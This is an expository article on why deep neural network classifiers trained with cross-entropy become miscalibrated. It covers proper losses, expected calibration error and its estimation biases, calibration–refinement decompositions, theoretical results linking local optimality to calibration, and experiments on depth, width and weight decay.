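# Miscalibration of deep neural networks trained with cross-entropy

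## Cross-entropy, confidence and calibration

A neural network classifier assigns a probability to each class an input might belong to. The network is calibrated if these probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the images to which a calibrated network assigns a 0.8 probability of showing a cat, about 80% do show a cat. Calibration matters wherever people act on the probability as well as the label. A hospital might send a scan to a physician whenever the network's probability for its diagnosis is low, but this check would miss any wrong diagnosis to which the network assigned a probability of 0.99.

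Most deep neural network classifiers are trained by minimizing cross-entropy, a loss that is large when the network assigns little probability to the correct class. Cross-entropy should favour calibration, since its expected value is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. Yet the deep image classifiers of the mid-2010s were trained with this loss, and their predicted probabilities were well above their accuracy.

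### Logits, softmax and the loss

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. They can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, here 0.67. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence to 0.87 but leaves the predicted class the same. Training can therefore make a network more confident without changing any of its predictions, by scaling up the logits.

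For a single example, cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class, and training minimizes the average over all examples. Statisticians call this the negative log-likelihood (NLL). With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

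Cross-entropy depends only on the probability predicted for the true class, yet in expectation it favours correct probabilities for all the classes. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) gives an example. On one image of class 1, the predictions (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) have the same loss. But over a population of images whose true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2, 0.0), the expected loss of predicting $(s_1, s_2, s_3)$ is $-(0.8 \log s_1 + 0.2 \log s_2)$, and only (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) minimizes it. That prediction has an expected loss of 0.50, compared with 0.64 for the overconfident (0.95, 0.05, 0.0) and 0.59 for the underconfident (0.6, 0.4, 0.0).

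A loss is strictly proper if only the true probabilities minimize its expected value. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) that a proper loss guarantees calibration at its minimum only in the limit of infinite data. A real network is trained to minimize the average loss over a finite training set, not the expected loss.

### Two definitions of calibration

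The strict definition concerns the whole vector of probabilities. Write $f(X)$ for the vector that a classifier outputs on input $X$, and $Y$ for the true class. The classifier is calibrated if, for every vector $p$ and every class $y$,

$$P(Y = y \mid f(X) = p) = p_y$$

Of all the inputs that receive the vector (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), 70% should belong to the first class, 20% to the second and 10% to the third.

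The weaker definition concerns only the predicted class $\hat{Y}$ and its confidence $\hat{P}$. It requires that, for every confidence level $p$,

$$P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

so that predictions with confidence 0.8 are right 80% of the time. With two classes the definitions coincide. With three or more they can come far apart, as a small example in *Evaluating model calibration in classification* by Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) makes clear. Their imaginary classifier outputs only two vectors, each half of the time. Where it outputs (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the true frequencies are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Where it outputs (0.4, 0.6, 0.0), they are (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). The confidence is 0.6 in both cases, and the classifier is right 70% of the time in one and 50% in the other, or 60% overall. By the weaker definition it is perfectly calibrated, even though all six of its probabilities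 are wrong.

Confidence doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, which can matter in practice. Vaicenavicius and colleagues imagine a car whose classifier is 90% sure that there is no living creature on the road. The confidence is 0.9 whether the remaining 10% goes to "person" or to "animal", but that could change how the car ought to behave.

Most studies nevertheless measure the weaker property because it is easier to check. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, describe it as by far the most used notion when there are more than two classes. Checking the strict definition requires many test inputs with nearly the same probability vector, and with hundreds of classes hardly any two vectors are alike. Confidence is a single number, so inputs are easy to group by it. Silva Filho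 and colleagues accept the weaker notion as valid in its own right, but complain that later authors do not always appreciate how much weaker it is.

A classifier is overconfident on a group of predictions when its average confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident when its average confidence is below its accuracy. A single wrong prediction at confidence 0.95 does not show that a network is overconfident, just as one dry day does not show that an 80% forecast of rain was wrong.

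### The reliability diagram and the expected calibration error

Two test inputs almost never receive exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Meteorologists were already doing this in 1920. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from that year that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40 to 49% bin, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little too low.

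A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated classifier lies on the diagonal, an overconfident one below it and an underconfident one above it. For two-class problems, the horizontal axis often shows the probability of one fixed class instead. Overconfidence then appears as points below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left, since the probabilities are too extreme at both ends. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so authors often print a histogram of the confidences next to it.

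The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in a bin, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence.

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions. It makes 60 of them at confidence 0.95 and gets 51 right, an accuracy of 0.85 and a gap of 0.10. It makes the other 40 at confidence 0.70 and gets 26 right, an accuracy of 0.65 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE weights each gap by its share of the predictions, which gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. This equals the difference between the average confidence, 0.85, and the overall accuracy, 0.77, because the network is overconfident in both groups.

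However, the ECE alone doesn't show whether a network is overconfident, because the formula uses only the size of each gap between confidence and accuracy. If the network had got 30 of the 40 less confident predictions right, it would have been underconfident on them by 0.05, and the ECE would still be 0.08.

### Two biases in the estimate

Binning can hide error. If all 100 predictions in the version with 30 correct answers in the second group go into one wide bin, the average confidence is 0.85 and the accuracy is 0.81, so the estimate drops from 0.08 to 0.04. This happens because the underconfidence in one group cancels part of the overconfidence in the other.

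Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, leaving sampling noise aside, the binned error never exceeds the true error. For any choice of bins, they also constructed a case in which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49, out of a maximum of 1. In that case, the classifier's probabilities are too high for half of each bin and too low for the other half.

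Real networks are less perverse, but the effect is visible in them too. Kumar and colleagues took VGG16, an image network with an accuracy of 64.3% on the 1,000-class ImageNet collection, adjusted its confidences with a standard correction and measured what error remained on 25,000 images. With 15 bins, the usual number, the error appeared to be about 0.02. Finer bins revealed that it was at least twice that. (They used a root-mean-square version of the error, and report that the finding also holds for the ECE.)

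Small samples cause the opposite bias. If a perfectly calibrated network makes ten predictions in a bin, all with confidence 0.9, nine correct answers give a gap of zero. But chance will often produce eight or ten, and the absolute value in the formula counts either as an error of 0.1. The average gap for such a bin is about 0.07, even though the true gap is zero. With 1,000 predictions in the bin, the average falls below 0.01.

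Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by simulating predictions with known calibration and with confidences distributed like those of real image networks. The upward bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, which have no real error for binning to average out. In a further simulation, detecting a calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 test examples. With fewer than 500, only errors larger than 10% could be detected reliably.

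Changing the number of bins reduces one bias but increases the other, and Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number grows with the sample size. Bin placement also matters. Modern networks give most inputs very high confidence, so nearly all predictions fall in the top few bins when the bins have equal width. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out that those bins then get practically all the weight in the ECE. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, bins that each held the same number of predictions gave a consistently smaller bias than bins of equal width.

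Minderer and colleagues compared many versions of one family of image networks and found a nearly linear relationship between ECE and classification error, but the number of bins determined whether the more accurate versions appeared better or worse calibrated. The small-sample bias is weaker for accurate models, because the share of correct answers in a bin fluctuates less when it is close to 1. Vaicenavicius and colleagues argue that ranking two classifiers by their ECE estimates alone is unjustified, since the biases of the two estimates may differ. They prefer to test whether each result is compatible with perfect calibration. A difference of a percentage point or two between published ECE figures is thus weak evidence that one model is better calibrated, particularly if the papers used different bins or small test sets.

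### Calibration without information

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still give no information about which class an input belongs to. Kumar and colleagues describe a collection of photographs, half of dogs and half of cats, and a classifier that outputs a probability of 0.5 that each one shows a dog. Half of the photographs do show dogs, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated, even though its output is the same for both animals. In any classification problem, a classifier that always predicts the base rates, meaning the overall frequencies of the classes, is calibrated by construction. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove more generally that a classifier is calibrated if it outputs the true class frequencies given a chosen feature of the input, however crude that feature is. A typical problem therefore has infinitely many calibrated classifiers, most of them much worse than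 the best one.

Cross-entropy distinguishes a classifier that always predicts 0.5 from one that reliably tells dogs from cats. The first has a loss of 0.69 per photograph, while the second can have a loss close to zero.

Chidambaram and Ge measured an accuracy of 85.14% and an ECE of 0.094 on ImageNet for a widely used vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They then replaced all its confidences with one constant, the accuracy they had measured on 10,000 separate images. This did not change the predicted classes or the accuracy. The ECE fell to 0.0018, lower than with any of the serious corrections they tried, but the cross-entropy more than doubled, from 0.65 to 1.45. In a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE, as many do, this useless procedure would have looked like the best method available, so Chidambaram and Ge want authors to report a proper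 loss alongside the ECE.

Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence while keeping the differences between its predictions. After training, researchers fit a single number, the temperature, on held-out data and divide all of the network's logits by it. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

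### Small networks in 2005, deep networks in 2017

For some time, neural networks had a good reputation for calibration. This owed much to *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005), which compared ten learning methods on eight two-class problems, ranging from letter recognition to medical data. Each model was trained on 4,000 cases. Several methods distorted their probabilities in characteristic ways. Boosted trees, which combine many decision trees built one after another, gave probabilities too close to the middle. Naive Bayes, which treats input attributes as independent within each class, gave probabilities too close to 0 and 1. The neural networks' reliability diagrams stayed close to the diagonal, and correction seemed to help them a little on only one of the eight problems. On average, it made their probabilities slightly worse.

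The diagrams make all the methods look somewhat better calibrated than they should, because for each problem they show only the best-calibrated of many variants of each model. But uncorrected neural networks were still among the three best methods, together with random forests and bagged trees, in a separate comparison where models were chosen by their performance on 1,000 held-out cases and results were averaged over repeated trials. A more serious limit is that these were shallow networks on two-class problems with between 14 and 200 input attributes, which is a very different task from sorting photographs into a hundred categories.

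Twelve years later, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reported "with great surprise" that modern neural networks were no longer well calibrated. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate than LeNet, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. Both networks classified the same photographs, so the change from simple two-class problems to image recognition cannot by itself explain the difference in calibration.

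Vaicenavicius and colleagues later saw a similar contrast on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes. Their reliability diagrams gave no reason to reject the hypothesis that LeNet was calibrated, but gave less support to it for two deep networks, a ResNet and a DenseNet. Their ECE estimates were less clear, and could be lower for the deep networks than for LeNet, depending on the bins. Guo and colleagues also varied the depth, width, normalization and weight decay of their networks to find out what had changed since 2005.

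## What minimizing a proper loss guarantees

The ResNet's overconfidence is consistent with the theory of proper losses. The classical argument guarantees calibration only under three conditions, none of which deep networks fully meet. A more recent theorem replaces them with a weaker condition, which some networks plausibly come close to satisfying.

### Entropy plus a divergence

Suppose that the true class probabilities for an input are $q = (q_1, \dots, q_K)$ and that a classifier predicts $p = (p_1, \dots, p_K)$. The true class is $k$ with probability $q_k$, so the expected cross-entropy is $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_k q_k \log q_k$ splits it in two:

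$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = \underbrace{-\sum_k q_k \log q_k}_{\text{entropy of } q} + \underbrace{\sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}}_{\text{divergence of } p \text{ from } q}$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the class is, and the classifier has no influence on it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. This follows from the inequality $\log t \le t - 1$, which is an equality only at $t = 1$. Summing over the classes with $q_k > 0$,

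$$-\sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k} = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} \le \sum_k q_k \left( \frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1 \right) = \sum_k p_k - 1 \le 0$$

The divergence is therefore zero only if $p_k = q_k$ for every class. In the earlier example with true probabilities (0.8, 0.2, 0.0), the entropy is 0.50, the lowest possible loss, and the divergence is the extra 0.14 in the overconfident prediction's loss.

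Averaged over all inputs, the expected loss is lowest only when the classifier reports the true probabilities essentially everywhere. Such a classifier is calibrated.

The argument applies to the expected loss, not to the loss on a finite training set, where each photograph usually appears once, with one label. If 80% of all photographs similar to a given blurry one show cats, the expected loss is lowest when the model assigns "cat" a probability of 0.8. But if the training set contains only one such photograph, labelled "cat", the training loss is lowest when the model assigns "cat" a probability of 1.

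The argument also assumes that some setting of the network's weights would produce the true probabilities, and that the optimizer finds this setting. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, point out that real training considers only networks of a given size and design. It also relies on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps and can only be expected to find an approximate local minimum.

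These conditions are sufficient for calibration but not necessary. The base-rate classifier, for example, is calibrated but uninformative. So a network may be calibrated even if its loss is above the minimum.

### Calibration error and refinement error

A network's excess loss can come from miscalibration or from a failure to tell the classes apart. To separate the two, let $C$ be the vector of true class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same output $f(X)$. Given the output, the class follows the distribution $C$, so the derivation above works again with $C$ in place of $q$:

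$$\text{expected loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(f(X), C)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

Here $d$ is the divergence and $e$ is the entropy. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that every strictly proper loss splits this way for any finite number of classes, and each loss has its own divergence and entropy. For squared error, the divergence is the squared distance between the two vectors. According to Silva Filho and colleagues, older papers call calibration "validity" or "reliability", and refinement "sharpness" or "resolution".

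Suppose a network sorts photographs of cats and dogs into two equal groups. It gives each photograph in the first group a 0.9 probability of showing a cat, but only 70% do. It gives each one in the second group a probability of 0.1, but 30% show cats. Its cross-entropy is 0.76, the sum of a calibration error of 0.15 and a refinement error of 0.61. A classifier that always predicts 0.5 has no calibration error and a refinement error of 0.69, so it has the lower total loss, even though the network's outputs contain more information. Bröcker observes that no general rule determines how a proper loss ranks two uncalibrated forecasts, because poor calibration in one can outweigh poor resolution in the other.

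Refinement error has two parts. One is loss that no classifier could avoid, because the inputs don't determine the class. The other arises when a classifier gives the same output to inputs whose true class probabilities differ.

The calibration error in this decomposition differs from the ECE in that it covers the probabilities of all classes and measures the gap with a divergence. The three-class example of Vaicenavicius and colleagues has an ECE of zero but an infinite calibration error under cross-entropy, because one of its vectors gives probability zero to a class that occurs 20% of the time.

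Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, restated both terms as the results of an optimization. Let $g$ be any function that takes the classifier's output and returns another probability vector. Then

$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g \text{Loss}(g \circ f), \qquad \text{calibration error} = \text{Loss}(f) - \min_g \text{Loss}(g \circ f)$$

The calibration error is the part of the loss that the best post-processing of the outputs would remove, and the refinement error is the part that would remain. The best $g$ replaces each output with the true frequencies $C$. In the example, it turns 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.1 into 0.3, and the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.61. With a finite sample, a search over all functions would badly overfit, so Berta and colleagues search a small class such as temperature scaling. They use these estimates to track calibration and refinement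 error during training, and find that the two errors reach their minima at different times.

### No post-processing can help a calibrated predictor

This leads to a test for calibration that does not mention the true probabilities of individual inputs. Błasiok and colleagues state it for two classes, where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability that the label $y$ is 1. For any strictly proper loss $\ell$, a predictor $f$ is perfectly calibrated if and only if every function $\kappa$ from $[0,1]$ to $[0,1]$ satisfies

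$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))]$$

Suppose first that $f$ is calibrated, and consider all inputs with output $v$. A fraction $v$ of them have label 1. Since the loss is proper, no single prediction for this group has a lower expected loss than $v$, so replacing $v$ with $\kappa(v)$ cannot reduce the expected loss. Averaging over all values of $v$ gives the inequality.

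Now suppose $f$ is not calibrated. Let $\kappa(v)$ be the true frequency of label 1 among inputs with output $v$. This frequency differs from $v$ for some share of the inputs. Since the loss is strictly proper, changing the prediction for those inputs from $v$ to $\kappa(v)$ strictly lowers the expected loss, so the inequality fails.

Błasiok and colleagues had not seen this exact claim in earlier work, but they trace the idea to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, who characterized calibration in a similar way for squared loss in 1998. The condition is a kind of local optimality, because it compares a predictor only with post-processed versions of itself. A predictor can therefore satisfy it while its loss is far above the minimum. Decision trees satisfy it easily. A tree gives the same probability to all inputs that reach the same leaf, and post-processing changes only the numbers on the leaves.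 If those numbers already minimize the expected loss, the tree is calibrated even if its splits are crude.

### The quantitative version

A neural network can't be expected to compute every $\kappa$, since some jump abruptly between neighbouring values. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gradual adjustments $\kappa(v) = v + \eta(v)$, where $\eta$ is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes between any two outputs by no more than the outputs differ. The post-processing gap, pGap, is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that such an adjustment can achieve.

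They measure miscalibration with the smooth calibration error:

$$\text{smCE}(f) = \sup_{\eta} \, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x)) \, \eta(f(x))\bigr]$$

where $\eta$ ranges over the 1-Lipschitz functions from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,1]$. It is zero exactly when $f$ is perfectly calibrated. Unlike the ECE, it doesn't jump when the predictions change slightly. Suppose half of the inputs always have label 0 and the other half always have label 1. A constant prediction of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If a predictor outputs 0.49 for the first half and 0.51 for the second, its exact ECE leaps to 0.49, but its smooth calibration error is only 0.0049.

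For every predictor and every distribution,

$$\text{smCE}(f)^2 \le \text{pGap}(f) \le 2\,\text{smCE}(f)$$

Both halves come from expanding a square. Adjusting the prediction by $\eta$ changes the expected squared loss by $-2\,\mathbb{E}[(y - f)\eta] + \mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$. The second term is never negative, so the loss can't fall by more than twice the smooth calibration error. The other half comes from adjusting the prediction by $\beta\eta$, where $\eta$ is any allowed adjustment and $\beta = \mathbb{E}[(y-f)\eta]$. The change is then at most $-2\beta^2 + \beta^2 = -\beta^2$, so the loss falls by at least $\beta^2$.

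For cross-entropy the adjustments must act on the logit, here $t = \log(v/(1-v))$. Otherwise the upper bound fails. If a predictor outputs nearly 0 and nearly 1 where the true frequencies are 0.1 and 0.9, its smooth calibration error is about 0.05, but adjusting its probabilities can save an arbitrarily large amount of cross-entropy. With 1-Lipschitz adjustments that move the logit by at most 4, and a version of the smooth calibration error defined on logits,

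$$2\,\text{smCE}_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \text{pGap}_{\text{logit}} \le 4\,\text{smCE}_{\text{logit}}$$

The ordinary smooth calibration error is never larger than the logit version, so it is at most 0.1 if no allowed adjustment lowers the expected cross-entropy by more than 0.02. Temperature scaling with a temperature above 1 is an allowed adjustment as long as it moves no logit by more than 4. If such scaling noticeably lowers a network's expected loss, the network is not locally optimal in this sense.

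A small smooth calibration error is a weaker assurance than perfect calibration. It means, up to a factor of 2, that a small average change in the predictions could make them calibrated. But *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that some proper losses can still be as high as possible. For example, a predictor that outputs 0.51 whenever the label is 0 and 0.49 whenever it is 1 has a smooth calibration error of about 0.005, yet anyone who acts only when the prediction is above 0.5 makes the wrong decision every time. Adding a little random noise to the predictions restores a guarantee for all bounded proper losses.

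*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extended the equivalence to any number of classes and to the weaker definition of calibration. A classifier satisfies the weaker definition exactly when shifting the predicted class's logit by an amount that depends only on the confidence cannot lower the expected cross-entropy.

### A miscalibrated logistic regression

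Logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the input features, plus a constant, through the two-class softmax. An older version of *Probability calibration*, a page in the user guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, stated that logistic regression "returns well calibrated predictions by default" because it directly optimizes cross-entropy. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with one input feature and unlimited data.

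In their example, half of the cases have label 0, with $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have label 1, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression cannot represent these probabilities because they rise in steps, and it can only produce a smooth S-shaped curve.

By symmetry, the best curve has the form $1/(1 + e^{-ax})$, and minimizing the expected cross-entropy numerically gives $a \approx 1.45$. In the overlap between −1 and 1, the predictions rise from 0.19 to 0.81, although the true probability is 0.5 throughout. Above 1, they rise from 0.81 to 0.99, although every case has label 1. The model is overconfident in the overlap and underconfident outside it, and its predictions differ from the true probability by 0.12 on average.

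A constant prediction of 0.5, which is the curve with $a = 0$ in the same family, would be perfectly calibrated, but its cross-entropy is 0.69, compared with 0.42 for the fitted curve. About 0.08 of the fitted curve's loss is calibration error. The rest is refinement error, and no classifier could have less, because the fitted curve gives each value of $x$ a different output. Minimizing the loss within this family therefore produces a curve that is somewhat miscalibrated but separates the classes much better than the constant prediction.

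At the minimum, small changes to the constant or the slope no longer lower the loss, so $\mathbb{E}[y - f(x)] = 0$ and $\mathbb{E}[x(y - f(x))] = 0$. The first equation makes the average prediction equal to the overall frequency of label 1, which statisticians call the balance property. Calibration is a much stronger condition, because it requires the errors to average to zero at each output value. A later version of scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* claims only that logistic regression is "more likely" to be well calibrated, and it mentions the balance property.

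Temperature scaling can't repair this model, because it only changes the slope, which is already optimal. A curved adjustment of the logit, flatter in the middle and steeper outside, would lower the loss, but the result would no longer be a logistic regression. Błasiok and colleagues conclude that the model family should include post-processed versions of its own members.

### The argument for deep networks

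Deep networks come much closer to having this property, since a few extra layers can compute a gradual adjustment of the output. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why many newer networks are well calibrated. If a network were badly calibrated, a gradual adjustment of its output would noticeably lower its test loss. Its developers could have lowered the loss similarly by adding a few layers and retraining, so a network trained until no such easy improvements remain should be nearly calibrated.

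One version of this argument is a theorem. Suppose training minimizes the expected squared loss plus $\lambda$ times a measure of complexity, such as depth. Suppose also that any allowed post-processing of a network gives another network in the same family and adds at most 1 to its complexity. Then post-processing the trained network can't lower its expected loss by more than $\lambda$, or the processed network would have been the minimizer. The smooth calibration error is therefore at most $\sqrt{\lambda}$, which is 0.01 for $\lambda = 0.0001$. Applying this result in practice is heuristic, because it relies on the hypothesis that SGD behaves as if it were minimizing such a penalized loss, and nobody has identified the penalty.

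A companion paper, *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), shows that minimizing squared loss without a penalty gives multicalibration at most network sizes. Multicalibration means calibration within every sufficiently large group of inputs that a small network could identify. If a network violates this, adding a few units would lower its loss. But the lowest achievable squared loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so it can drop sharply at only a limited number of sizes. At all other sizes, a network that minimizes the expected loss is nearly multicalibrated. For groups that a 10-unit network can identify, and an error of at most 0.1, there are no more than 1,200 exceptional sizes. The result holds even if no network in the family can represent the true probabilities. The theorem does not show that SGD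 finds the minimizer, or how much data it would need.

Błasiok and colleagues also conjecture that post-processing $f$ is a simple update for SGD in a deep network, so SGD would have made it by the end of training. They call this speculative and have no proof that SGD on natural data produces a calibrated network. They note that such a proof would first need precise definitions of "network", "SGD" and "natural data". Nakkiran and colleagues likewise prove the equivalence but assume that language models come close to local optimality.

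All of these results concern the expected loss. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, analyse training on a finite sample, for two-class models with a penalty $\lambda$ on their squared norm. If the model family is closed under post-processing, the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most $\sqrt{\lambda + \text{err}}$, where err is the gap between the objective value the optimizer reached and the minimum. On new data, the bound has additional terms that depend on the richness of the family and shrink with more training examples.

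The closure condition is demanding. Fujisawa and Futami studied it for kernel methods, which predict by comparing an input with the training examples. They show that it holds for the Laplace kernel with one input feature, but not for the Laplace kernel with several features or for the Gaussian kernel. They still obtain a bound where the condition fails, but halving that bound can take 16 times as much data instead of 4 times. In *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, Futami and Nitanda (2025) derive conditions that guarantee both accuracy and calibration for two-layer networks. Their bound on new data is the smooth calibration error on the training data plus a generalization gap, so it guarantees little when that gap is large.

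Błasiok and colleagues give the same reason for the overconfidence of the 2017 networks. Those networks fitted small training sets so closely that they classified every example correctly, and a network can be locally optimal on its training loss but not on its test loss. The two losses are nearly equal when the dataset is very large. The argument about developers also applies only to those who care about test loss. Developers who select networks by accuracy have no reason to remove miscalibration that temperature scaling could correct.

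## The 2017 experiments on depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

The overconfident ResNet of 2017 differed from the well-calibrated LeNet in many ways. Image networks had gained layers and filters, most now used batch normalization, and their designers relied less on weight decay. To find out which changes mattered, Guo and colleagues varied them one at a time and measured error and ECE. ECE was higher in deeper networks, wider networks and networks with batch normalization, and it was lower with more weight decay.

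These results became the standard explanation. Wang's survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) repeats that greater depth and width increase calibration error, and names high capacity as the general cause. Later experiments support the weight decay result for networks that would otherwise be overconfident. But they also show that increasing network size improves calibration on some datasets and worsens it on others, and the effect of batch normalization seems to depend on where in the network it is placed.

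### How miscalibrated the standard networks were

Besides the experiments on these four factors, Guo and colleagues trained a range of well-known networks, following the procedures in the papers that introduced them. The table gives their results on the two CIFAR datasets before any correction, in per cent, with ECE computed using 15 bins.

| Network | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 ECE |
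|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 15.6 | 3.0 | 44.9 | 4.9 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 5.9 | 3.3 | 26.5 | 10.4 |
| ResNet, 110 layers, stochastic depth | 5.6 | 4.1 | 24.9 | 12.7 |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 7.0 | 4.5 | 28.0 | 15.0 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 6.2 | 4.6 | 27.8 | 16.5 |

The old and new networks differ clearly in calibration on CIFAR-100. The difference looks small on CIFAR-10, where the ECE is 3.0% for LeNet and 4.6% for the ResNet, but an accurate network has little room to be overconfident. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so if a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE can't exceed its error rate. LeNet's ECE on CIFAR-10 is about a fifth of its error rate, while the ResNet's is about three quarters. Assuming the ResNet was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was 98.4% and its accuracy was 93.8%.

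The same consideration applies to the two datasets with an ECE below 1%, which contain street photographs of house numbers and Reuters news articles. The networks misclassified only 2% and 3% of the test cases, and Guo and colleagues note that the ratio of ECE to error was comparable to that on other datasets.

Two other comparisons in these results are relevant to the causes of miscalibration. Stochastic depth is a form of regularization that skips randomly chosen layers during training. It lowered the 110-layer ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 12.7% and its error from 27.8% to 24.9% without changing the number of layers in the network. A three-layer text classifier trained on about 9,000 newsgroup articles had an ECE of 8.0%, compared with 5.5% for a 152-layer ResNet trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the text classifier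 shows that a network doesn't need to be deep to be badly calibrated.

### Depth and width

A network's depth is its number of layers. The width of a convolutional network is the number of filters in each layer. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image to detect one pattern. Adding depth or width increases the network's capacity, the range of functions it can represent, and makes the training set easier to fit.

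Guo and colleagues tested depth and width separately with ResNets on CIFAR-100. One series varied the number of layers, with 64 filters in each, and the other varied the number of filters per layer in 14-layer networks. Added depth and width can reduce classification error, but the ECE grew substantially in both series. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated. Guo and colleagues suggest that a network which already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, and that a larger network can do this to a greater extent.

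Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, examined size on a much larger scale. They used a public collection of 39,234 network designs, built for research on architecture search, in which a program chooses the design of a network. Each design was trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet with very small images, for a total of 117,702 networks. Of the designs, 32,768 differ only in the number of filters in each of five layers, which ranges from 8 to 64, so comparing them tests the effect of width at fixed depth.

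On the reduced ImageNet, calibration worsened as the networks grew, but on CIFAR-10 it worsened over the first few size groups and then improved. Tao and colleagues also looked separately at networks with the same number of filters in every layer. Going from 8 filters to 64 raised the ECE on the reduced ImageNet from 3% to 8% but made only a modest difference on CIFAR-10. The width effect found in 2017 therefore reappeared on the reduced ImageNet, the harder dataset, but reversed on CIFAR-10.

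A possible explanation is that a network's overconfidence can't exceed its error rate. Extra filters let a small network fit the training images more closely, which makes it more confident. Once a network is nearly certain of every prediction, its confidence can hardly rise further, so adding filters can only reduce its test errors, which lowers the ECE. Networks may reach this point well before 64 filters on CIFAR-10, but may not reach it at all on the reduced ImageNet.

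Tao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but two observations fit it. Among their networks with more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the more accurate ones were better calibrated, but the pattern disappeared when they included the weaker networks. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) similarly reports a linear relationship between final test error and ECE among networks large enough to fit their whole training set.

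Tao and colleagues suspect that survivorship bias explains the belief that small networks are better calibrated. They argue that researchers seldom study architectures that perform poorly, and so overlook small networks that are also badly calibrated. Their data contain many such networks. Among designs that differ in how the layers connect, those with fewer parameters were not reliably better calibrated, and their ECE varied more between designs. But survivorship bias can't explain the rise on the reduced ImageNet, because that analysis includes every combination of widths.

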